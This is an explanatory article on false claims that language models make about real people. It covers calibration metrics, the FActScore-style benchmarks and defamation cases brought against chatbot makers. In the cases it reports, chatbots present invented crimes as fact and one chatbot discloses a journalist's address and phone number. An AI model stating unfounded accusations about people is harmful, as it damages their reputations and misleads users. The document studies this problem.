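# Invented facts about people in language model output, and whether models can report their confidence

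## How a model produces a claim about a person, and what it means to be calibrated

Large language models are the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use these chatbots to find out who somebody is, and the answers are often right. But sometimes an answer gives a person a degree, a prize, a date of birth or a criminal record that belongs to somebody else or to nobody, and the false sentence looks just like the true ones around it. Researchers call this a hallucination, meaning a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. Biographies are convenient for studying the problem because they can be split into small claims that a checker can look up one at a time. Researchers also study whether a model can attach a meaningful probability to each claim, so that claims given 70% turn out true about 70% of the time.

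### How a biography comes out, one token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words; the string "DEEPSEEK", for instance, can go in as D, EEP, SEE and K. Given the text so far, the model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If x is the user's request and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps:

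p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model is writing a biography of Albert Einstein and has reached "He was born in the year". It will put nearly all the probability on 1879. For an obscure chemist, it might put 6% on 1957, 5% on 1961, 5% on 1954 and smaller probabilities on thirty other years. The program still picks one year, and the reader sees only "She was born in the year 1957", not the probabilities of the alternatives. Developers can lower a setting called temperature to make the program favor more probable tokens, and at the lowest setting it always picks the most probable one. The answer is then repeatable, but 1957 may still be wrong.

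Once the model has sampled a year, the later tokens depend on it as they do on the rest of the text. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, list this "path dependence" among the sources of hallucination, because an early error affects the text that follows. If the model has named the wrong university for the chemist's doctorate, it becomes more likely to name a professor from that university as her supervisor.

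The probabilities come from training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides into stages. In pretraining, developers run the model on a very large collection of text and adjust the strengths of its internal connections so that it gives more probability to the tokens that came next. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. This stage produces a base model, which has only learned to predict text.

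Nothing in pretraining marks a sentence as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the consequence with photographs of pets. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs from millions of labelled photographs, but no algorithm, however advanced, can learn to predict each pet's birthday, because birthdays follow no pattern that a picture could reveal. Spelling and matching brackets do follow patterns, so errors in them disappear as models grow. A private person's date of birth, like the pet's, follows no pattern that a model could learn.

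Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, and reward some outputs and penalise others. The rewards may be based on human preferences or, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, on an automatic check of whether the answer is correct. At this stage a model can also learn to answer "I don't know", which is called abstention.

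People usually interact with a system built around one or more models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that adds a chat window, content processing and web access. When such a system searches the web, it adds text from the retrieved pages to the request, and the model writes its answer from both. Those pages may supply a birth year that pretraining text hardly mentioned. But the model still generates the sentence token by token, and it can misreport the page. An error rate for a chatbot is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether search was on.

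### Errors copied and errors composed

Researchers disagree on what a hallucination should be measured against. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), counts an output as a hallucination when it conflicts with the training data or with the text the user supplied, and criticises earlier surveys for confusing this with factual error. By that definition, a model that faithfully repeats a falsehood from its training data has not hallucinated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for plausible falsehoods, whatever their origin. The second definition suits claims about people better. Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, but they can look up a conviction or a degree, and a person wrongly called a fraudster has the same grievance whether the model invented the accusation or repeated it from its training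 data.

The origin of a false claim still matters to anyone who wants to prevent or detect it. Large collections of text contain many factual mistakes, and models reproduce some of them, which Kalai and colleagues call "garbage in, garbage out". Models also assemble false claims that no source made. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that a base model will produce errors of this second kind even if every sentence in its training text is true.

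In May 2025, Kalai's group asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation, without web search. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, gave a title from Carnegie Mellon in 2002, DeepSeek gave a different one from Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama gave a third from MIT in 2007. All three titles and years were wrong. Because the answers differed, and each combined a well-known university with a believable topic in machine learning, they look much more like inventions than copies of an error on one web page, though nobody traced them through the training data.

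Asking a model the same question several times gives another clue to whether its answer is invented. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use "confabulation" only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They distinguish these from consistent errors that a model learned from bad data. When asked repeatedly, a model will tend to give different birth years for an obscure chemist but repeat the same popular myth about a film star, which makes the myth harder to catch this way.

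### Ten claims, six of them true

When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time, so a single dry day doesn't prove the forecast wrong. Likewise, when a calibrated model makes claims about people with 70% confidence, about 70% of those claims are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that measuring calibration requires only a confidence score for each claim and a verdict on whether the claim is correct.

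Suppose a model writes a biography with ten claims, six true and four false, and gives each a 90% probability of being true. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A lower score is better. The squared difference is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for each true claim and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 for each false one, so the score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. If the model had given each claim a 60% probability, the squared differences would have been 0.16 and 0.36, and the score would have been (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24.

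The best single probability to assign here is 60%. If the model assigns the same probability p to all ten claims, its Brier score is 0.24 + (p − 0.6)². The second term is the penalty for miscalibration, which is 0.09 when p is 90%. When p is 60%, it is right on average, and the score is still 0.24.

A model that gives every claim 60% confidence is calibrated if six in ten are true, but its reader can't tell which four are false. To help the reader tell them apart, the model has to give true claims higher numbers than false ones. This second property is called discrimination, and a common measure of it is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than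 chance.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, looks only at the other property. The analyst sorts claims into bins by stated confidence (say 50–60%, 60–70% and so on), takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of true claims, and averages the gaps, giving bins with more claims more weight:

ECE = Σ (claims in bin / all claims) × | share true in bin − average confidence in bin |

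Here are four ways of scoring the same ten claims.

| Confidence stated | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every claim | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 60% for every claim | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 80% for five claims, four of them true; 40% for the other five, two of them true | 0.20 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 99% for the six true claims; 95% for the four false ones | 0.36 | 0.37 | 1.00 |

The last row ranks the claims perfectly but has the worst probabilities of the four. A reader who knew to distrust the 95s could pick out every false claim, but one who took the numbers at face value would believe all ten. The row also shows a weakness of ECE, which is 0.37 when all ten claims share one 90–100% bin but 0.39 when each stated number has its own. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that published values depend on such choices, which authors rarely justify, and that a model can push its ECE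 towards zero by stating its overall accuracy every time. The Brier score is less vulnerable to this, since it rates the third row better than the second.

They also consider AUROC less useful than calibration once a model is in use. That seems right for software that acts on the confidence score, but someone with time to check only four claims in a biography needs the ranking that AUROC measures more than calibration.

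Ten claims are far too few to establish calibration in practice. Even if each claim independently had a 60% chance of being true, exactly six of the ten would be true only about a quarter of the time.

### Token probability, agreement and stated confidence

Calibration is calculated the same way wherever the confidence score comes from, and researchers get the score in at least three ways. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) groups the methods into those that read the model's probabilities, those that check whether repeated answers agree, and those that have the model state its confidence in words.

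Token probability is the probability a model assigns to each next token as it generates an answer. It exists for every answer, but some companies do not let outsiders see it. On a multiple-choice question, where the answer is a single letter, it is close to the model's confidence in that answer. When the answer is a sentence, it is the probability of that particular wording. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which might reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If these replies had probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the model would be certain that the capital is Paris, even though no single reply had a probability above 50%. Longer answers also score lower because more token probabilities are multiplied together, so many researchers take an average per token.

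Measuring confidence by agreement among repeated answers avoids depending on how each answer is worded. The researcher asks the same question many times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and takes the largest group's share as the confidence. If three of ten answers give the chemist's birth year as 1957, that year gets a confidence of 30%. Semantic entropy, a measure proposed by Farquhar and colleagues, summarises how widely the meanings vary. Repeating the question takes more computing, and a copied error can still score 100% if the model gives it every time.

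Stated confidence is a probability or an expression of certainty that the model writes out, such as "I am 90% sure". Papers often call it verbalized confidence, and *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) already distinguished it from token probabilities. The program draws the tokens in "90%" like any others, and no rule in the procedure ties that figure to the probability the model gave to "1957" a moment earlier. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) accordingly treats a printed probability as a separate signal from the token probabilities. Of the three, ordinary users normally see only stated confidence, along with hedges and refusals.

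The three signals can disagree about the same answer, so a finding that "the model is calibrated" is incomplete without the signal it applies to. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons of the signals reached different conclusions, and finds that their ranking can change with the measurement method even when the answers stay the same.

Pretraining gives a reason to expect decent calibration from base models in the first two signals. Nakkiran and colleagues imagine a model that gives its favoured answers 70% probability but is right on only 60% of them. Shifting some probability away from those answers would lower its pretraining penalty, and they argue that pretraining should produce such an easy improvement. Part of their argument is proved and part is conjecture, but their experiments fit it. They measured agreement among samples from Qwen, Gemini, Mistral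 and Llama models on four sets of questions. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. Post-trained models were not reliably well calibrated either. Plots that OpenAI published in 2023 had already shown GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matching its accuracy before reinforcement learning and diverging from it afterwards. Developers seldom publish such checks now. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model families or releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

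A model can be well calibrated in this sense and still invent things. In the chemist example, it gave 1957 a probability of 6%. If the model is perfectly calibrated, years given 6% are right 6% of the time, so a program that draws such a year and states it as fact, without the probability, will be wrong 94% of the time.

There are three questions to answer about the claims models make about people. The first is how often the claims are false, which depends on who the question is about and how often the model abstains. The second is why they are false, since copied errors, composed errors and a habit of guessing call for different remedies. The third is whether any of the model's three kinds of confidence is lower for false claims than for true ones.

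## People whom chatbots falsely accused of crimes

Most of the named cases on the public record concern invented crimes, because people are more likely to sue a chatbot's maker over a false murder conviction than over the wrong doctorate. These cases are a poor guide to how often models err, but they show in some detail how a model can attach a false accusation to a real name.

In some cases the crime was real and the accused person was connected to it as a reporter or whistleblower. In another, a search engine merged information about two men with almost the same name. In the rest, nobody has found any text that the accusation could have come from. This grouping is informal. The courts and journalists involved don't use it, and several cases fit more than one group.

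### Real crimes, wrong role

In 2024 the German journalist Martin Bernklau typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot to see how it handled the articles on his culture blog. Copilot described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric hospital and an unscrupulous mortician who had exploited grieving women. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*, which draws on reporting by the broadcaster SWR, Copilot also called it "unfortunate" that a man with such a past had a family, and gave his full address and telephone number, with a route planner.

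Bernklau had spent decades covering trials for abuse, violence and fraud in Tübingen, and he suspects that Copilot mistook the reporter for the defendant. Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, explains the error statistically in Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024). He writes that Bernklau's name appeared so often near words about crime that they became the most likely words to follow it. Researchers use the term co-occurrence for two names or words appearing together in text, regardless of how the text relates them. A model makes a spurious association when it turns a co-occurrence into a false statement.

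This is a plausible guess, and Thorne presents part of it as one when he writes that Bernklau's articles "must presumably" have been in the training data. Copilot also cited web pages, including videos of the opening of a Hitler museum, of the Nuremberg trials and of the footballer Per Mertesacker singing the national anthem. Only the fourth linked video was Bernklau's. The confusion may therefore have arisen while the model was combining retrieved pages rather than from its training, since a byline above a crime report could mislead a model at either stage.

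Microsoft removed the false claims, but they came back within days. Copilot's answers about Bernklau later stated that an AI system had falsely labelled him a criminal. Thorne describes this as an automatic response that Microsoft engineered. The Decoder's writer, however, got a similar answer from Perplexity, another company's chatbot, which cited the SWR report. Press coverage of the error may therefore have helped correct it, since chatbots that search the web can find that coverage.

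ChatGPT also falsely stated that Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, had served time in prison over a bribery case. Hood was the whistleblower in that case, as two media lawyers recount in Business Day. Here too, the person was connected to the crime, and the output misstated only his role. Accounts of a bribery scandal presumably name the whistleblower close to the people who went to prison, which may explain the error, though nobody has traced its source.

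A quick check can miss these errors. Someone who searched for "Hood" and "bribery", or for "Bernklau" and "child abuse trial", would find plenty of pages containing both terms, and would have to read them to learn how the two are connected.

### Two men in one summary

In 2023 Microsoft's search engine, Bing, generated a summary that combined details about Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator who calls himself the Aerospace Professor, with those of Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist, as if they were one man. Lawyers at Quinn Emanuel quote its opening, "Jeffrey Battle, also known as The Aerospace Professor". The summary gave the educator's details, followed by the word "However" and the other man's sentence of eighteen years for seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States.

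This case has the clearest cause of all of them. The law professor Eugene Volokh, who keeps a running count of American lawsuits over AI libel, describes it in Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* as a merging of two unrelated documents about similarly named people. Each half of the summary was true of one of them, so the model did not need to invent an event. The error was to connect the halves through the surname, as if they described one person. A checker who looked up the prison sentence on its own would find good sources for it.

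Battle sued in federal court in Maryland in July 2023. At Microsoft's request, the court sent the dispute to arbitration and put the case on hold. *Defamation in the AI Age*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, found no sign in the docket that the arbitration had finished. The dispute has therefore produced no public ruling on whether a summary that combines two true statements can be defamatory.

### Accusations that nobody has traced

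Arve Hjalmar Holmen, from Trondheim in Norway, asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder the third, and had been sentenced to 21 years in prison (Smith, 2025, *A man filed a complaint against OpenAI saying ChatGPT falsely accused him*). The crimes and the sentence were invented, but ChatGPT correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

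The privacy organisation noyb, which took up Holmen's case, searched newspaper archives and found nothing that connected his name with a murder. This makes it less likely that the model copied an error or confused him with a namesake, but does not rule out either. The accurate details are harder to explain, because a model might guess a large Norwegian city correctly but is less likely to also guess that he has three sons.

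Holmen may have supplied the correct details himself. A model's answer depends on the whole conversation so far, and noyb told The Decoder that he had earlier asked about his brother and discussed other things in the same chat. If he mentioned his sons or Trondheim in those messages, that would explain how ChatGPT got these details right, but noyb published only a screenshot of the accusation. According to noyb, ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats was off, and other accounts produced the same false story. The results from other accounts would be strong evidence against this explanation, but noyb has not shared them.

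The Decoder could not reproduce the claim with ChatGPT, Mistral, Gemini, DeepSeek or Claude. For ChatGPT this is weak evidence, because OpenAI had already changed the system. The Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025) notes that an updated model no longer made the accusation. The cause remains unknown.

Much more is documented about the case of Mark Walters, an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights. On May 4, 2023, according to the complaint that Volokh excerpted in Reason's *First (?) Libel-by-AI (ChatGPT) Lawsuit Filed* (2023), the journalist Fred Riehl used ChatGPT to research a lawsuit. The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had sued the attorney general of Washington state, alleging political harassment. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) describes the exchange. Riehl first pasted in passages from the foundation's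 complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then gave it a link to the document, and ChatGPT replied that it had no internet connection and could not open the file. Riehl kept trying and eventually got a summary that wrongly described the lawsuit as involving allegations of embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer, whom it named as Walters.

The foundation and the lawsuit were real, but ChatGPT invented the embezzlement and Walters's job as treasurer. It could not read the linked document, and the lawsuit was newer than its training data, so its later summary could not have been based on the document. The model probably followed the usual format of a legal summary, which includes a defendant and an accusation, and filled in plausible details for both.

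It is less clear why Walters's name filled one of them. Thorne writes that Walters had never worked for the foundation, but that his show's similar aims would have linked the two statistically. (Thorne's article also says Walters won his lawsuit, which he lost.) The law professor Eric Goldman gives a simpler reason in his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, which says that Walters was the foundation's East Coast media spokesperson. If so, this case is more like Bernklau's than it first appears, because the name came from a real association even though the crime had no source.

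In *Murray v. Alphabet*, a Utah man alleges that Google's AI Overview, a summary shown with search results, attributed sex crimes to him. Volokh points out in Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again* that Murray says the accusations appear only in the Overview, and does not accuse Google of repeating a false web page. No court has tested this claim yet. If Murray is right, the model may have invented the story, or, since Murray is a common surname, it may have attached another man's record to him, as Bing did with Battle.

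Murray's case also has the most detailed account of harm. He says that strangers asked him about the "charges" in shops and at gas stations, that clients cancelled contracts, and that his house cleaners' mother kept them away and called him a "sex offender" around town. He says that when he tried to explain, many people believed Google over him.

The longest list of accusations concerns Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and conservative activist. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge, Adams (2026), lists 22 statements that Starbuck says Google's AI products made between August 14 and October 17, 2025. They include claims that he raped a minor, was convicted of assault in 2001, stalked an ex-wife who does not exist, and pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Starbuck alleges that the sources Google's AI gave were also fabricated. Google does not contend that any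 of the statements are true.

Many of the accusations changed from one day to the next, which would fit what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulation, although Starbuck may also have been asking different questions. One accusation recurred. Four of the 22 statements placed him at the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. Meta's chatbot had produced the same falsehood in 2024, and Starbuck sued Meta over it in April 2025. News stories about that lawsuit would have put his name next to the riot on many web pages, where Google's systems could have found it a few months later. Nobody has shown that this happened, and it cannot explain Meta's original error. If it did happen, press coverage helped to spread the error about Starbuck, whereas it helped to correct the record about Bernklau.

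### Disclaimers, fault and the right to accurate data

Walters was the first of these plaintiffs to get a full ruling. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes his case as apparently the first lawsuit anywhere to allege that a chatbot produced defamatory content. In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI before trial.

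Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably take it as describing actual facts. Cason's first reason was that a reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output that way. ChatGPT had told him that it could not open the link and that its knowledge stopped at a certain date, and OpenAI's terms warned of inaccurate output. Riehl already knew that ChatGPT made things up. He also sat on the foundation's board, and he established within an hour and a half that the accusation was false.

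Cason also found no fault by OpenAI. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, and he did not rebut an expert's testimony that OpenAI led the industry in reducing such errors. Walters argued that releasing a product known to hallucinate was negligent. Cason answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however much care it took. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. He had also admitted in his deposition that the output did him no harm.

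The court's reasoning about disclaimers matters most for other people, and lawyers dispute it. Goldman observes that if a disclaimer is enough to defeat a claim, "this litigation genre is moot". Volokh argues, in a post he includes in Reason's *Large Libel Models*, that a statement can be defamatory even when its readers know there is a considerable risk of error. The South African lawyers in Business Day doubt that a disclaimer would be enough in their own courts. Riehl was also an unusually well-informed reader. Murray's neighbours had no board seat and no pleadings to check against what Google showed them, so the ruling may not apply to a case like his.

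Holmen's complaint relies on privacy law instead of defamation law. A defamation claim normally requires that a third party received the statement, and Holmen is the only person known to have received this one. The complaint cites Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires companies to keep personal data accurate. This argument does not depend on whether anyone believed the answer, and noyb, which filed the complaint, argues that a disclaimer cannot excuse a breach. In March 2025, noyb asked Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust its model, and to fine the company.

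Deletion is an awkward remedy here because the training data may contain no false sentence to remove. noyb searched for a text that the model could have copied and found none, and the model may have composed the accusation from general patterns. OpenAI could still train the model to decline questions about Holmen, or filter its answers. Either would stop the accusation from reaching users, but wouldn't show where it came from.

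The central issue in *Starbuck v. Google* is what a company must do after someone tells it about an error. Starbuck complained publicly to Google in December 2023 and again in February 2024, and Google's legal department received letters from him on July 31 and August 12, 2025. The first of the 22 statements came two days after the second letter. In Walters's case, by contrast, there was no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the particular answer would probably be false.

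On July 24, 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the case. She did not follow *Walters* because Cason had decided it on evidence, whereas Google's disclaimers were not yet in the record. Reason's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) explains that Delaware courts require only that the alleged facts be conceivable at this stage, which is an easy standard to meet. Walters, who eventually lost, had also survived a motion to dismiss in January 2024, as Brown and Hummel (2024) reported in *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*.

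Part of Starbuck's case rests on the chatbot's statements about itself. He alleges that Google's AI generated statements that it had shown falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system he accuses of constantly fabricating things. Adams replied that the statements might conceivably be true, and that discovery could settle the matter. Google's objection seems stronger as a matter of evidence. A model can generate a precise number of users the same way it generates a birth year, and unless Google had connected the model to usage logs, the number would have no better basis than its claims about the shooting or the ex-wife.

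By Volokh's count, the eighth and ninth American lawsuits of this kind were filed in mid-2026. They concern a subtler error, which is presenting a real accusation as a court finding. The Securities and Exchange Commission had accused Sergii Grybniak of fraud and of selling unregistered securities. A court ruled against him on registration and left the fraud allegations undecided, and he later settled without admitting anything. AI systems from Google and xAI then allegedly reported that a federal court had found him responsible for fraud. Newspapers have long faced libel suits over the same mistake.

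None of the lawsuits described here had produced a judgment against an AI developer by the time of the *Starbuck* ruling. Hood's dispute ended in early 2024 after OpenAI corrected the outputs, and Meta settled with Starbuck in August 2025. Nine American lawsuits in about three years is a very incomplete count of false accusations because it omits people who settled privately, complained to a regulator or never learned what a chatbot had told others about them.

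## Biographies checked claim by claim: the FActScore study and its successors

To measure an error rate, which lawsuits can't supply, researchers have to pick the people before seeing any answers and then check everything a model writes about them. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) did this for 183 people. Its measure, usually written FActScore, is still in use, and several later studies reuse the same 183 names.

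### From a biography to a percentage

Min and colleagues drew the names from Wikidata, a public database of people, places and things, and kept only people who have a Wikipedia page. They sorted them into 20 groups, by five levels of fame and four regions of the world, and sampled evenly from the groups. They measured fame by how often Wikipedia mentions a person or how often readers open the person's page, whichever number is larger. The lowest level covers numbers below 100, and the highest starts at 100,000. Obscure people probably make up a larger part of this sample than of the names users type into chatbots, which lowers the average score.

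The researchers prompted each system with "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name, and set aside the answers in which it abstained. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, then split each remaining biography into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and human annotators corrected the split. Whole sentences would have been too coarse a unit, since about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

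Freelance fact-checkers looked up each atomic fact in English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. One sentence about Ylona Garcia's television work, for example, became eight facts. Wikipedia supported four of them, including her appearance in the programme *ASAP*, but not her appearances in two other programmes. The checkers marked the remaining two facts, that those programmes are TV shows, as irrelevant because they belong in her biography only if she appeared in the programmes. The sentence scores four out of eight. A second checker repeated the work for a tenth of the biographies, and the two agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on which system wrote the biographies.

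If y is one biography, its score is

f(y) = supported atomic facts in y / all atomic facts in y

and a model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. This is the model's factual precision with Wikipedia as the source. Min and colleagues tested three systems from 2022 and 2023, one of which, PerplexityAI, searched the web. In the table, the shares of unsupported and irrelevant facts are recalculated from their label counts so that they cover answered prompts only.

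| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts declined | 0.5% | 14.2% | 9.3% |
| Atomic facts per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| Supported (FActScore) | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Not supported | 43% | 32% | 12% |
| Irrelevant | 14% | 10% | 16% |

On average, a ChatGPT biography contained about 35 facts, of which 20 were supported by Wikipedia, 11 were not, and 3 or 4 were irrelevant.

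PerplexityAI could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page. It lost more points to irrelevant facts than to unsupported ones, because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Without the irrelevant facts, its score would have been about 85%. Some of the irrelevant facts were true of somebody else. One biography in the study, written for the name John Estes, described the actor William Estes, the same kind of mistake Bing made with the two Battles. PerplexityAI's citations didn't help a reader find the errors, since 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported sentences had one.

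Hand-checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. It retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a language model whether each atomic fact is true or false. The best variant for each system came within two percentage points of the human score, partly because true facts marked false offset false facts marked true. It was less reliable on individual facts. Most later work uses automatic checking of this kind.

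### Obscure people and late sentences

ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the least known. The other two systems also did worse on obscure people. PerplexityAI's score dropped by half even though it uses search, whereas earlier studies of short questions had found that models with search did about equally well on rare and common subjects.

Wikipedia's coverage might explain some of this, because its articles on obscure people are often short, and a true fact missing from Wikipedia counts as unsupported. Min and colleagues took 30 unsupported facts that ChatGPT had given about rare or very rare people and searched the whole web for them. They found support for three, including the publication of a memoir by Hibo Wardere. The sample is small, but even if a quarter of the facts outside the supported 16% were true, the score for the least known people would rise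 only to 37%, still less than half the score for the most famous. Most of the fall therefore seems to be real. Experiments described later, which control how often a model sees each fact, are better suited to showing why it happens.

Precision also fell from the beginning of a biography to the end in all three systems. Min and colleagues offered two explanations. One is that biographies tend to open with nationality and profession, which training text mentions more often than later details. The other is that early errors might lead to further errors, as in the example of the chemist, where naming the wrong university makes naming the wrong supervisor more likely.

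Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested these explanations on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with the same 183 names. When they asked for longer biographies, precision fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. These scores are much higher than ChatGPT's 58.3%, but part of the difference may come from how the facts were checked. Zhao and colleagues searched Google for any fact that Wikipedia did not support, and did not label irrelevant facts separately.

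To test whether errors spread, they made the first sentence of each biography false and had GPT-4o continue from there. In their example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. Precision in the next sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and precision over everything after the first sentence rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%. In unaltered biographies, a fact that followed an unsupported one was slightly more likely to be unsupported itself (a correlation of about 0.1), but the effect disappeared after that. This is good evidence against a general build-up of errors, but weaker evidence about the chemist, because little in an actor's career depends on his exact birthday, whereas a false university or employer could affect several later claims.

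Zhao and colleagues also ruled out the length of the preceding text as the cause. They kept a section on the person's career at 200 words and varied the length of the section before it, and precision in the career section barely changed. They concluded that the model uses up the facts it knows well and then adds less certain ones, which they call "facts exhaustion". In support of this, they compared 400 words on one topic, such as early life, with 200 words on each of two topics. Covering two topics raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 points at the same total length, a large effect compared with the four points lost between 100 and 500 words. They measured only the model's output, so the experiment can't show what the model knows, but the result fits Min and colleagues' first explanation better than their second. A user who wants fewer errors can therefore ask for a shorter biography, though it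 will leave out some true details.

### Do larger models invent more?

Min and colleagues used the automatic version to score biographies of another 500 people, written by twelve models. GPT-4 was about as precise as ChatGPT, but it declined fewer prompts and gave 61 facts per biography, compared with ChatGPT's 37. Within a model family, larger models were more precise. Alpaca's precision rose with each increase in size, from 7 billion to 13 billion to 65 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Human-written biographies scored well above those from all twelve models.

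In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) generated biographies with Pythia models, which all trained on the same data and differ mainly in size. For very rare people, the larger models produced more atomic facts and also more invented ones. Ivgi and colleagues say this partly disagrees with Min and colleagues, whom they read as finding that larger models hallucinate less.

Much of this disagreement may come from comparing counts with shares. If a small model writes 20 facts and gets 4 right, its precision is 20% and it has made 16 false claims. A larger model that writes 40 facts and gets 10 right has a higher precision, 25%, but has made 30 false claims, nearly twice as many. The two groups also studied different kinds of models, since Alpaca and Vicuna had gone through post-training whereas these Pythia models were base models, and the Pythia result concerns only very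 rare people.

One experiment by Ivgi and colleagues does report shares. They took questions that ask for a list, such as manga drawn by a given artist, and replaced each subject with a made-up name, so that no answer could be right. Invented facts made up about 15% of the answers from Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters and over 30% from larger ones. This hardly makes the smaller models more honest, because they more often filled the list with repeated answers. Readers notice a repeated answer more easily than a new and plausible one, so the larger models' errors are harder to catch.

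### Omissions, missing evidence and padding

A model can raise its precision by writing less. A biography containing only five safe facts would score 100%, and declining to write about difficult names doesn't lower a model's score. Min and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reporting the abstention rate and the number of facts alongside the score. They also show a biography of Mary I of England that gets the facts right but never explains how she returned to the line of succession. *Beyond Precision* (2026) therefore also scores biographies of the 183 people on recall, the share of the expected information that the model included.

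SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator of 2024, approaches the problem with a target number of facts, K. It splits an answer into atomic facts, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, drops irrelevant ones and checks the rest with Google. If T is the number of facts checked and S the number supported, then

precision P = S / T, recall R = min(1, S / K), F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

With K at 20, a biography of five supported facts has perfect precision but a recall of 0.25, so its F1 is 0.40. One with 30 facts, 20 of them supported, has an F1 of 0.80. This recall measures only quantity, so 20 trivial facts count as much as 20 important ones. The score also depends heavily on K. *HalluLens* reports that on SAFE's own test questions, GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0 with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in that comparison, 92.8, but an F1 of only 73.5 with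 K at 64.

In *VERISCORE* (2024), Song, Kim and Iyyer changed which claims get checked. Their measure, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, leaving out opinions and advice, and uses the neighbouring sentences to work out whom "he" or "she" refers to. It then searches for each claim and has a language model judge it against up to ten results. VeriScore is still in use, for example in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), with GPT-5 as the judge.

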